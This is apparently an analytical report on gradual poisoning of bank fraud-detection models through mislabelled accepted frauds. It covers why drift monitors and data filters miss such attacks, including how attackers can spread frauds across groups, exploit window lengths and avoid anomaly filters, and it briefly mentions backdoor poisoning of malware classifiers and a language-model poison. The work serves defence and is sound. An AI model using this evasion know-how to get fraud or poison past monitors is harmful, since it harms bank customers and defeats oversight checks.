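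With q at 80%, a 180-day window leaves a third of the accepted frauds mislabelled, mostly because no one will ever report them. A 30-day window leaves 71% mislabelled, mostly because the reports haven't arrived yet. A firm that shortens its window to keep up with new fraud therefore mislabels a much larger share of the accepted frauds in its training data.

Late fraud reports repair later models, but they often arrive too late for the first one or two retrainings after a fraud. A fraud that is 15 days old at the first monthly retraining has a 69% chance of being mislabelled. The chance falls to 38% a month later and 27% the month after that, then levels off near 20% until the payment leaves the training window.

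A long window helps less against a new attack. If the attack began 60 days ago, none of its frauds is older than that, so W in the formula should be 60 even if the bank trains on a full year of data. In that case, 55% of the attacker's frauds are mislabelled. If the attack began two weeks ago, 84% are.

The mislabelled share is higher when fraud is growing, because more of the frauds are recent. In the Paladini study's limited-knowledge attacks, the sums stolen grew by at least 21% a week. If the number of accepted frauds grew by 21% a week throughout a 180-day window, the mislabelled share would be 56% instead of 33%. This calculation still assumes that each victim reports independently. One complaint may lead the bank to the attacker's other payments, which would bring the share down quickly.

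### Which frauds does anyone report?

The value of q depends on whether the fraud leaves someone with a reason to complain. Measured reporting rates are hard to find, so the comparison below is based on reasoning about who loses money and who would notice.

| Type of fraud | Who might report it | Why the label may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen card or hijacked account | The customer, on seeing an unfamiliar payment | Small payments are easy to overlook |
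| Scam in which the customer authorises the payment | The customer, on realising the deception | This may take months, and some victims are ashamed |
| Account opened by a criminal | The lender, or a person whose identity the criminal used | No honest customer watches the account, and an unpaid loan can look like ordinary debt |
| Mule account, which receives stolen money and passes it on | The victim of the original fraud, or the victim's bank | The account holder may be an accomplice |
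| False dispute | The merchant or the bank | The complaint itself is dishonest |
| Money laundering | Usually nobody involved in the payment | Sender and recipient both want it to go through |

Stolen cards are the most favourable case for the bank, because the cardholder knows she didn't make the payment and wants her money back. If nearly all victims complain, most of the labels in a long training window will be correct.

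Feedback can also be wrong, because a scam victim at first believes the payment is legitimate and may even tell the bank so if an investigator phones. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* quotes the British banking association UK Finance as saying that victims of romance scams make around ten payments on average before they realise what has happened. If a victim made one payment a month, the first would have been in the training data as a legitimate payment for about nine months by then.

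UK fraud losses are shifting towards these slower cases. In the first half of 2026, losses to authorised scams rose by 22% to £316 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). If that continues, a reporting delay that a bank measured on stolen cards will become a worse guide to the delay across all its fraud.

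When a victim of a mule network honestly reports a fraud, most of the transfers involved can still go unlabelled as fraud. In the rings in *PixSim*, six accounts receive money from victims and a hub collects it. The money then moves through four more accounts and a final aggregator to exit accounts. A victim can dispute only the payment she made. Each onward transfer comes from an account holder who won't complain, so it keeps its default label unless the banks trace the money and update the records of every account along the way. In the simulator, the first onward transfer happens after a median of three minutes, long before most victims have reported anything.

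Money laundering is the extreme case because there are hardly any reports, so late ones can't repair the labels. If only 10% of laundering payments ever get a correct label, about 92% are still mislabelled in a six-month window. Extending the window to a year lowers that by one percentage point.

### How reimbursement rules affect reporting

A victim who expects a refund has a stronger reason to report a scam. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Ramsey explains in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that the victim normally gets the money back within five business days, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost.

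Before the rules took effect in 2024, firms reimbursed 60% of the money, and the outcome depended heavily on the victim's bank, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). In the 18 months to March 2026, firms reimbursed 88% for claims that the rules cover (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The two figures cover somewhat different claims, but a typical victim now has much more to gain from coming forward.

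The number of claims fell after the reimbursement rules began, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* attributes to better prevention by firms. The official figures include only scams that victims reported, so they can't show whether a larger share of victims now report. For example, if 100,000 people fall for scams and 60% report them, the banks receive 60,000 claims. If prevention cuts the number of victims to 70,000 and 80% of them report, the banks receive only 56,000 claims, even though the labels have improved.

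Sharing the cost of refunds may also improve labels at the receiving bank, which used to have less reason to care when a customer received stolen money. It now has to pay part of the refund, so it has to deal with the claim, which it can use to label the account as a mule. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the reimbursement requirement was a significant reason why firms strengthened their fraud controls, though not the only one.

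Victims of small scams still have less reason to report them, because firms can deduct up to £100 from a claim unless the customer is vulnerable. Someone who lost £80 may get nothing back. A gradual attacker who uses scams and starts with small sums would therefore begin with these victims. The rules also exclude international and cryptocurrency payments.

A bank also has to be careful about which payments it labels as fraud. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, but the payments in those claims were still frauds. Of about 438,300 claims in the 18 months, roughly 136,800 fell outside the rules. If the training system labels a payment as fraud only when the bank pays a refund, the model will learn to treat some well-documented scams as legitimate. The gap between refunds and actual fraud could be even larger on Pix. *PixSim* gives figures equivalent to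 300 contested payments per million, of which the banks accept 56 as fraud. Some of the other 244 complaints were presumably mistaken or dishonest, but others may have been real frauds that the victim couldn't prove.

Reporting delays affect even national statistics. UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, put losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams in 2025 at £576.4 million, a rise of 19%. Frontier Economics, which counts a scam on the date of the payment, estimated that losses had fallen by £73 million a year. Ruth Ray of UK Finance objected that data based on payment dates are incomplete, because many victims of romance and investment scams realise only much later that they were deceived. A bank's training data for the most recent weeks are incomplete for the same reason.

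### False disputes

A customer can also buy something, receive it and then claim that a thief made the payment. If the bank believes her, it labels a legitimate payment as fraud, and the next model gives higher fraud scores to honest customers who make similar purchases. False claims accounted for 4.5% of fraud dollars in a survey covered by PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), about double their share a year earlier. Because this is a share of dollars, a bank can't infer from it what fraction of its fraud labels are wrong.

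When fraud is rare, false disputes can change the recorded fraud rate much more than unreported frauds can. In the earlier example, adding 400 unreported scams to 10,000 evening transfers lowered the recorded rate only from 0.20% to 0.19%. If 400 customers instead make honest transfers of the same kind and then dispute them, the true rate is 0.19%, but the recorded rate rises to about 4%. A model trained on these labels would start blocking transfers that are almost all legitimate.

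Most people who make false claims only want the money, and the damage to the model is a side effect. An attacker could make false claims to cause false alarms and push the bank into loosening its threshold, but this would be conspicuous because every dispute names a customer. UK banks can also refuse a claim if they have evidence that the customer was complicit.

Late evidence can correct these labels too, for example when a merchant proves that the customer received the goods. But as PYMNTS notes, a bank can catch a false dispute and still lose the money. If the bank labels its training data based on refunds rather than investigators' findings, the payment stays in the data as fraud even though the bank's staff know it was genuine.

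## Can drift monitoring tell an attack from ordinary change?

Late fraud reports leave many accepted frauds mislabelled in the training data, but a bank can look for signs of an attack in the payments themselves, using the drift detectors it already runs to tell when a model is out of date. These detectors compare recent data with a reference period and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. Gradual attacks are hard to detect this way because they change the data very little, while customers' ordinary behaviour changes it a lot.

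### The population stability index

Banks often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, the bank divides the values of one feature, or the model's scores, into bins. It works out each bin's share of payments in the reference period, p, and in the recent period, q. Then

PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) · ln(q / p)

A bin adds nothing if its share hasn't changed, and a positive amount if the share has moved in either direction. Suppose that customers make larger payments before Christmas:

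| Size of payment | Share in October (p) | Share in December (q) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €50 | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| €50 to €200 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Over €200 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

The total is 0.12, so Christmas shopping would prompt an investigation under the usual thresholds. Below 0.10 the bank does nothing, between 0.10 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may need to rebuild the model. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to work that Lewis published in 1994.

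A gradual attack would not raise the population stability index (PSI) to its warning level of 0.1. In the Milan simulations, attackers with limited knowledge added at most about 114 accepted frauds to some 475,767 transfers. If all 114 fell into a bin that normally holds 1% of transfers, the bin's share would rise to 1.024% and the PSI would be about 0.000006, less than a ten-thousandth of the warning level. The attacker would have to add about 27,000 transfers to that bin to reach 0.1.

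Lowering the threshold only helps down to a point, because PSI is never exactly zero even when nothing has changed. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the customary thresholds without reference to error rates. As *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains, the right threshold falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of bins. With ten bins and a fixed reference, a standard approximation (the chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, divided by the sample size) gives the PSI that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time:

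| Recent payments | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 |
| 475,767 | 0.000036 |

Even with a threshold of 0.000036, the bank would probably miss the attack, because its effect is about a sixth of that. But in a sample of 100, chance alone raises the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a replacement that adjusts for sample size. The bank first decides how far each bin's share may move, and the test then checks whether the data have moved further than that. This prevents many pointless alarms, but it doesn't help against poisoning. The attack moves the bin by only 0.024 percentage points, which is within the limit even if the bank tolerates a change of only a tenth of a point.

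### Comparing two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't use bins. For every amount, it compares the share of payments at or below that amount in the two samples, and its result is the largest gap. With 475,767 payments in each sample, a gap must reach about 0.28 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the 114 frauds can create a gap of at most 0.024 points.

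Banks usually run this test on one feature at a time, so it misses changes in how features occur together, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2025). Suppose 20% of payments are large and 20% go to new recipients, but only 4% are both. If the overlap grew to 10% while the two totals stayed at 20%, separate tests on amount and recipient would not detect the change.

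Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests for differences between two samples of payments using all the features together. It compares the average similarity between payments in the same sample with the average similarity between payments in different samples. The two averages should be about equal if both samples come from the same distribution. To check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the bank pools the samples, splits the pool at random a few thousand times and counts how often a split gives a difference at least as large.

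None of these methods needs fraud labels, so label delay doesn't affect them. But a statistically significant result may not matter in practice. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes made a practical difference.

Label-free methods can also miss changes that matter. Solozobov altered data on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. Altering the features raised the PSI by up to 1.84. Altering only the relation between features and outcomes, P(y | x), left all four label-free measures in the study exactly unchanged. This was inevitable because a model gives the same scores to the same inputs whatever the outcomes turn out to be. A companion study on fraud-detection data found the same limit. A fraudster who copies a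 common kind of honest payment closely enough can change the relation between features and fraud while barely changing the features.

### Detectors that count errors

An error-based detector compares the model's decisions with the labels. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p over the i payments so far and its standard deviation

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It warns when p + s reaches p_min + 2 · s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3 · s_min.

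With correct labels, DDM can be quite sensitive. The model in the earlier table made 1,100 errors in 100,000 payments, so p is 1.1% and s is about 0.033 percentage points. If s stayed about the same, DDM would signal drift at roughly 66 more errors per 100,000 payments, so an extra 114 missed frauds would be more than enough. But if nobody reports those frauds, DDM counts them as correct decisions and the measured error rate falls slightly.

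Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN discards the older part. The window grows while results are stable, which helps ADWIN detect slow changes. A bank can run ADWIN on the model's scores, but ADWIN usually tracks the model's errors, which requires labels. If a bank retrains monthly and waits 60 days for reliable labels, an error-based alarm comes at least 60 days late, after about two retrainings.

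*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how systems typically respond to drift signals. At a warning, the system starts saving recent examples, and when drift is confirmed, it replaces the model with one trained on those examples. For a bank, the saved examples would cover a very short period and consist of the payments whose labels have had the least time to arrive.

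### Using a model to find and explain drift

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto et al., 2019) describes SAMM, a drift detector built at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. SAMM compares the fraud model's scores for the latest half-day of transactions with those for the three days before. When the scores differ by an unusual amount, it raises an alarm and trains a second model, a set of decision trees, to tell the recent transactions from the older ones. The transactions this second model most confidently classifies as recent are the most likely cause of the alarm.

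The researchers tested SAMM on five real fraud-detection datasets with more than 22 million online transactions. They gave data scientists 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from quiet periods, and asked how confident they were that each report showed a genuine alarm. The reports from alarms got significantly higher ratings. But when asked whether they could see a clear pattern in the transactions, the data scientists didn't rate those reports significantly higher overall. SAMM could find unusual periods but was less good at showing people what had happened, which a bank would need to know to recognise an attack.

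Pinto and colleagues designed SAMM for changes that happen over hours or days, and their data contained no artificial poisoning. Because the reference period moves forward with the data, a slow attack soon becomes part of it. The highest peak in one dataset came from the deployment of a new fraud model. This can make poisoning harder to detect, because a bank that expects scores to shift after retraining may reset its reference just when a contaminated model goes into use.

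*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, adapts statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to notice when production has gone off target. The team reports that its method detects drift more reliably than earlier ones when computing power is limited. A bank using it would still have to find out who caused the drift.

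### Looking at smaller groups

The 114 frauds stand out more if the bank monitors smaller groups of payments, such as those to recipients at one particular bank. Suppose that one group contains all 114 and that, as before, 1% of the honest payments in it fall into the affected bin:

| Honest payments in the group | Bin's share after the attack | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 475,767 | 1.02% | 0.000006 |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 0.008 |
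| 2,000 | 6.3% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 11.1% | 0.26 |

In a group of 2,000 payments, the attack reaches the usual warning level, and in a group of 1,000 it passes the level at which a bank might rebuild its model.

But the bank doesn't know in advance which group to watch, so it has to test them all. If it checks 10,000 groups every week with a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time, it gets about 100 false alarms a week. If it instead used a fixed PSI threshold of 0.1, with ten bins and 100 payments per group, about 3,500 groups would exceed the threshold by chance each week.

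The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 10,000 groups below 5% requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.0005% per test. An attack concentrated in one group would still trigger an alarm at this threshold. A group of 2,000 payments normally has about 20 in the affected bin, and a count of 134 would practically never occur by chance.

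If the attacker spreads the frauds evenly over ten such groups, each has about 31 payments in the bin instead of 20. Chance alone produces 31 or more in about 1.3% of groups. Among 10,000 groups, roughly 135 that the attacker didn't touch would look as suspicious as the ten that were targeted. The real number would probably be higher, because paydays and sales make payment counts vary more than they would by chance.

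Monitoring by group works best when the bank groups payments in a way that makes it hard for the attacker to spread fraud across many groups. Grouping by customer is a poor choice if each victim has only a few fraudulent payments. Grouping by recipient is more promising because the attacker has less choice about where the money goes.

### Changes that detectors miss by design

Large changes can escape detection too. Hinder and colleagues worked out which ones escape a detector that compares the data in two time windows. They assumed unlimited data, so that chance plays no part, and a distance measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Such a detector misses a change exactly when the average distribution is the same in every pair of windows that it compares. What it misses depends on how it chooses them:

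| Windows compared | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent windows of equal length, both moving forward | Patterns that repeat once per window length |
| A fixed reference period and a moving window | Patterns that repeat once per window length and have the same average as the reference period |
| A growing reference period and a moving window | Changes before monitoring starts, if the data then stay constant at their earlier average |

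A detector that compares each week with the previous one would miss a gang that commits the same frauds every Monday, if the frauds began before monitoring did. A detector that checks data only in batches can also miss a change that begins and ends within one batch.

Hinder and colleagues confirmed the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, using MMD. In one experiment, they compared a repeating pattern with a fixed reference period of 100 points. The smallest p-value was between 0.28 and 0.63 in most of the 500 runs, which is no evidence of drift. With a reference period of 150 points, the detector found the same pattern easily. An attacker therefore has to know the window lengths to exploit these gaps, and fewer changes escape detection if a bank uses several different lengths.

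It can even be useful for a drift detector to miss some changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings from adjacent time windows. With one-day windows, the detector responded to weekends, but with one-week windows, the weekly cycle cancelled out and the leak was the main change that remained. A bank could likewise choose window lengths that cancel out the effects of weekends and paydays.

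The table doesn't include a steady push in one direction. With unlimited data, all three designs would detect it, but in practice it can go undetected because each step is smaller than the random variation between windows. With a fixed reference period, the steps add up, but so do ordinary changes. In Solozobov's 11 years of loan data, natural drift alone pushed the combined severity score to its maximum in the later windows, so the score could no longer show whether anything else was wrong.

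*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature by combining its change from one period to the next with its total distance from where it started. The total distance separates a slow drift in one direction, which adds up over many small steps, from larger fluctuations around a fixed level, which mostly cancel out. The paper uses the score to choose stable features for detecting attacks in network traffic. Applied to payments, the score could reveal a slow trend caused by poisoning, but inflation would produce one too.

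### Attacks that imitate or disguise drift

Korycki and Krawczyk examine attacks that create false drift instead of the usual concern, hidden attacks. They distinguish two kinds. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted examples, such as ones with the wrong labels, which slow down or distort the model's adaptation to real changes. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a consistent pattern that looks like a new kind of behaviour. This can trigger unnecessary retraining or cancel out what the model should learn from a real change.

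Gradual poisoning of a bank's model has features of both. Each accepted fraud is a separate mislabelled example, but together the frauds may resemble a new habit among customers. The fraudster usually wants to avoid an alarm. But if alarms trigger retraining, the fraudster might also want to set one off when the recent data contains many contaminated payments.

Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector to resist these attacks using a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input. The detector reconstructs each example's features and label and records the error. A change in the trend of these errors from one batch to the next signals drift. During training, the detector reduces the influence of extreme examples and ignores features that seem corrupted. Because it uses labels, it can't check recent transactions until their delayed labels arrive.

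They tested it against five standard detectors on twelve data streams, which included network intrusions and attacks on internet-connected devices, but no payments. For the instance-based attacks they mislabeled 5% to 25% of examples, and for the concept-based attacks they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. The new detector ranked first on every stream under both kinds of attack. The classifier it controlled didn't lose accuracy sharply on any stream, even with a quarter of the labels wrong.

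The size of the detector's advantage is harder to state. The formula for the paper's main measure gives the share of performance lost to the attack, so lower values should be better. But the researchers treat higher values as better, and report 0.69 to 0.95 for their own detector under instance-based attacks, compared with 0.40 to 0.87 for the others. The ranking agrees with the accuracy results, but the values can't be the share of performance lost.

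Korycki and Krawczyk assume that malicious examples are a small part of the data and often come and go, while a real change becomes more and more common. A more basic difficulty is that this may not hold for banks, because a new scam is also a small part of a bank's payments and may stay small. A detector that ignores small, unusual groups could therefore protect the model from poisoning but also stop it from learning about new fraud. The wrong labels in the experiments were also random and at least 200 times as common as the accepted frauds in the Milan simulations.

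### Fooling a classifier and a drift detector together

An attacker who can fool a fraud-detection model may still set off the drift detector beside it. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a similar pair of defenses for malware. A classifier labels each new file as malicious or harmless. A drift detector then picks out the 500 files that look least like the training data, and analysts inspect them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file as harmless and the drift detector leaves it out of those 500.

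The attacker knew a tenth of the training files and used them to build surrogate models. In the poisoning attack, the attacker planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to harmless files, which entered the training set with correct labels. Against the classifier alone, the attack needed few poisoned files. On Bodmas, a collection of Windows files, 100 poisoned files (about 0.3% of the training set after balancing) made the classifier accept 87% to 100% of the malicious files with the trigger, depending on the surrogate. On a collection of Android apps, 500 poisoned files made it accept more than 99% of them.

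For drift detectors built on an autoencoder, more poison could make the combined attack less successful. An autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files apart in its compressed representation of the data to reconstruct each one accurately. Yang and colleagues argue that there isn't enough room for all of them near the centre of the harmless files, so the autoencoder moves files with the trigger further out, where they look unusual. In one Bodmas test, their average distance from the centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In other tests it hardly changed or even fell, so a bank couldn't count on this effect.

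The type of detector also mattered when the attacker changed the malicious files without poisoning the training data. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each class, and large changes that got a file past the classifier could make it unusual by this measure. Transcendent measures distance from the boundary between the classes. A file pushed far onto the harmless side can look typical by that measure, so the same large change could evade both the classifier and Transcendent. A bank gains more from a second model if that model relies on different information from the first.

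The analysts in this experiment could inspect a much larger share of new cases than bank investigators can. The 500 files were about 8% of the new Bodmas files and 12% of the new Android apps. The card investigators in the study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could check only a tiny fraction of each day's payments.

### When drift decides what the model learns

Yang and colleagues' defender also used the drift detector to choose new training data, adding the most unusual files to the old training set. This policy makes sense if labels are expensive, because a model learns most from examples unlike those it was trained on. But it lets an attacker get examples into the training set by making them unusual.

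Suppose a bank receives a million payments in a month and adds the 10,000 most unusual ones to its training data. A gang makes 1,000 strange but harmless payments between its own accounts, and the detector selects all of them. The gang made 0.1% of the bank's payments but supplies 10% of the new examples. Under Kloft and Laskov's formula, a detector that learned only from the selected payments could eventually move 0.11 radii, compared with 0.001 if it learned from every payment. Keeping the old training data would weaken the effect, but the selection would still multiply the gang's influence by a hundred.

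Checking the labels doesn't solve this problem, because the payments are legitimate. The gang wants to teach the model that a certain pattern is harmless, then use it for fraud later. Yang and colleagues deliberately simplified their test of the policy by assuming that every file added at retraining came from the attacker. In a bank, the strange payments would also compete for places with new products, holiday spending and real scams. They would draw attention to the gang's accounts too, like the decoys in an attack that causes false alarms.

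### What could separate an attack from ordinary change?

Since the size of a change doesn't reveal its cause, a bank needs to look at who is involved, which way the payments are moving and what retraining has changed. Ordinary events can imitate each of these signals, and there is little evidence from payments:

| Signal | Ordinary change that looks similar | Evidence from payments |
|---|---|---|
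| Sudden change in the model's scores | A sale, or a new model | Tested by Pinto and colleagues, without a poisoning attack |
| Concentration on linked accounts or recipients | A popular new shop or a charity appeal | No known test against gradual poisoning |
| Steady movement towards the blocking threshold | Inflation, or a growing business | No known test against gradual poisoning |
| Disagreement between frozen and retrained models | Any change that retraining is meant to follow | Compared at Coinbase, without a poisoning attack |

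The attacker can't easily avoid concentrating payments on the same recipient accounts, because using a new one for every payment would require many accounts. But many unrelated customers also start paying the same recipient when a new shop opens, so the bank needs to know more about the recipient, such as how old the account is and whether the money leaves immediately. The Milan simulations can't show how well this would work because they assigned the attacker's recipient accounts at random.

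The bank has to use a model that stays the same to detect steady movement towards the threshold. Suppose a model blocks payments with scores above 0.50, and poisoning works. The attacker sends payments of €300, €330 and €363 in three successive rounds. The model in use at the time might score each payment 0.45, because retraining has made it more tolerant, so a bank that monitored only those scores would find nothing wrong. A frozen copy of the original model might score the payments 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60.

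Inflation could make the frozen model's scores rise too, but it would usually affect many customers and payments of all sizes. An attack would more likely appear as a few groups of payments that stay just below the current threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold would leave a less regular pattern. Pinto and colleagues mention an earlier method, MD3, that counts cases in the region where a classifier is uncertain. A bank could adapt it to watch for payments gathering just below the threshold.

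Disagreement between the frozen and retrained models is the most direct sign that retraining has changed a decision. Payments that only the retrained model accepts deserve the most attention, although many will be legitimate payments that the frozen model is too old to recognise. Solozobov reports that the payments company Adyen runs "ghost" models in the background to detect when models diverge. The main weakness of comparing models, which Solozobov also notes, is that they may all get worse in the same way. If the bank froze its copy after the attack began, both models may be contaminated.

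Combining the signals would reduce false alarms. Suppose the retrained model accepts 2,000 payments in a month that the frozen model would have blocked. If these went to almost 2,000 different recipients, the most likely explanation is an ordinary change in behaviour. If 40 of them went to three recently opened accounts, the bank would have good reason to investigate those accounts and perhaps hold back the next update. It would also have at most 2,000 recipients to check, instead of every recipient its customers paid.

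This comparison would miss attacks that work mainly through the customer's profile, because both models use the same profile. In a simulation, researchers can remove the earlier frauds from the profile and score the payment again, but a bank would first have to identify which earlier payments were fraudulent.

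## Does cleaning or hardening the training data help?

A bank that can't recognise a gradual attack may still be able to protect its next model by removing suspicious records before training, or by training in a way that limits the influence of a few bad records. Most published methods assume that poisoned records look unusual, have labels that disagree with similar records, or do measurable harm individually. Accepted frauds often fit none of these assumptions, because they had to pass for normal payments to be accepted. The best results in the Milan simulations came instead from training the model to catch the attacker's first frauds, which left little contamination to clean up.

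### Removing unusual records

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues built a filter from a set of trusted records. They measured how far each trusted record lay from others with the same label. They set a distance limit for each label that would keep, for example, 99% of genuine records, and removed any new record beyond the limit for its label.

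They tested the filter against attacks that maximise damage and make no attempt at concealment. These attacks tend to put the poisoned records at extreme positions. With a distance limit at 99%, one version of the filter gave these error rates:

| Task | Clean data, no filter | 20% poison, no filter | 20% poison, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spam | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Telling the digit 1 from 7 | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

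The filter was less effective when the attacker only reversed the labels of randomly chosen genuine emails. With 20% poison, it reduced the spam error from 18.0% to 14.9%. Paudice and colleagues recommend checking a small fraction of the data by hand, but their trusted sets were as large as the training sets.

A gradual fraudster breaks the filter's main assumption, that frauds are more unusual than honest payments. A €300 transfer to a new recipient may be odd for one customer but ordinary among all of a bank's payments. If accepted frauds are no more unusual than honest payments, a limit that keeps 99% of honest payments also keeps 99% of the frauds. In the largest limited-knowledge attack in the Milan study, that limit would remove about one of the 114 accepted frauds, along with some 4,700 honest transfers. Those would be the most unusual honest transfers, which the model needs in its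 training data to avoid false alarms.

Attackers in other fields have also learned to avoid such filters. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a malware attack constrained to keep the poisoned files similar to harmless ones, and two attacks designed to get past a filter that discarded 15% of the training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poison for language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

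*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. Its attacker does less damage to lower the risk of detection, and gets past existing defences. The paper proposes BayesClean, a filter that judges each record against the model's uncertainty for that input, and reports that it reduces the damage. For a bank, this might mean allowing less deviation where honest behaviour is very predictable. But a fraud that closely follows the customer's habits would still pass.

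### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

*Curie*, by Laishram and Phoha, describes a method for finding records with normal features but abnormal labels. The method first groups records with similar features into clusters. It then adds the label as an extra feature, multiplied by a large weight, and calculates each record's average squared distance from the others in its cluster. This distance is large for a record whose label differs from its neighbours' labels. The method removes records whose distances are more than a set number of standard deviations (such as 1.645) above the mean.

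On the handwritten digits with 5% poison, the filter raised accuracy from 85.1% to 99.0% and reduced the false positive rate from 22.1% to 1.9%. When there was no poison, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Those experiments used two classes of digits in roughly equal numbers. Fraud is rare, and this could turn the filter against the bank. Suppose that all payments form one cluster, a share f of them have the label "fraud", and the label's weight is large enough to outweigh the other features. Each reported fraud then has a score that is

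√((1 − f) / f)

standard deviations above the average. If f is 1%, that is about ten standard deviations, so the filter would delete every reported fraud. It would keep the unreported ones, because their "legitimate" labels match those of their neighbours. In this example, reported frauds would survive only if they made up more than about 27% of the payments.

Laishram and Phoha left open whether an attack could both get past their filter and poison the model. Accepted frauds would probably do both. A bank could instead search its accepted payments for ones that resemble known fraud. KuafuDet, a system described in the 2025 malware paper, uses similarity to find malware it may have missed, then retrains on it. This approach makes better use of rare fraud reports, but it would miss a fraud that looks more like the victim's own payments than like any earlier fraud.

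### Testing whether a record does harm

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes another method, Reject On Negative Impact, which removes records that make a model less accurate. The defender trains the model with and without a record and compares the results on other data, ideally a trusted set. Paudice and colleagues object that this takes a great deal of computing. If one training run takes two hours, testing a million payments separately would take about 228 years on one machine. Paudice and colleagues also mention influence functions, which estimate a record's effect with less computing because they don't require retraining.

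The main problem is that one accepted fraud among hundreds of thousands of transfers has hardly any effect, and faster computing would not change that. The test also can't show that the model has become worse at catching frauds like the attacker's unless the trusted set contains similar ones. A poisoned record could even appear useful. If it makes the model more likely to accept €300 transfers to new recipients, the model may raise fewer false alarms on the honest transfers in the trusted set.

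Testing payments in groups, such as all those to one recipient, would be faster and reveal larger effects. But the bank would still need suitable examples of fraud in its trusted set.

### Allowing for wrong labels during training

A loss function measures how badly a model's answer fits a label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Paudice and colleagues tested a robust loss function that allows for wrong labels. Write ℓ(fraud) and ℓ(legitimate) for the loss that a payment would have under each label. If a share ρ of frauds has the label "legitimate" and no honest payment has the label "fraud", the corrected loss for a reported fraud is

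[ℓ(fraud) − ρ · ℓ(legitimate)] / (1 − ρ)

If a third of accepted frauds are mislabelled as legitimate, the corrected loss for a payment labelled "fraud" is 1.5 · ℓ(fraud) − 0.5 · ℓ(legitimate). The loss for payments labelled "legitimate" stays the same. Out of every three frauds, on average, the extra weight on the two reported ones makes up for the missing third.

Counting reported frauds more heavily works only if they are typical of all fraud. If victims of one kind of scam never complain, the bank has no reports of it to count. An attacker who chooses frauds that people are unlikely to notice violates this assumption, even if the bank has estimated ρ correctly.

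Estimating ρ is also difficult. Paudice and colleagues chose it by testing several values on the available data. The robust loss then reduced the damage to digit recognition, but the average error in spam detection was higher than with no defence when they reversed email labels at random.

A related approach leaves out the records that the model fits worst. Paladini and colleagues discuss one such algorithm, by Jagielski and colleagues, and doubt that it would suit payments, because frauds that imitate a victim's habits fit the model well. The approach might also delete the corrected records that a bank needs, because a fraud that the model accepted and the victim later reported fits the model very badly.

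### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that an attacker who controls no more than a certain number of training records can't change a given decision. One such defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned record reaches only one model, so m poisoned records can change at most m votes. Each changed vote shifts the gap between the two sides by two, so m records can't reverse a decision with a gap larger than 2m.

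This defence can work even when poisoned records resemble normal payments, but they must be few compared with the number of models. To protect against 114 accepted frauds, a bank would need at least 229 models, and they would all have to give the same answer. If it divided the Milan data this way, each model would train on about 2,080 transfers, only 21 of them fraudulent. If 1 in 1,000 transfers were fraudulent, each model would train on about two frauds.

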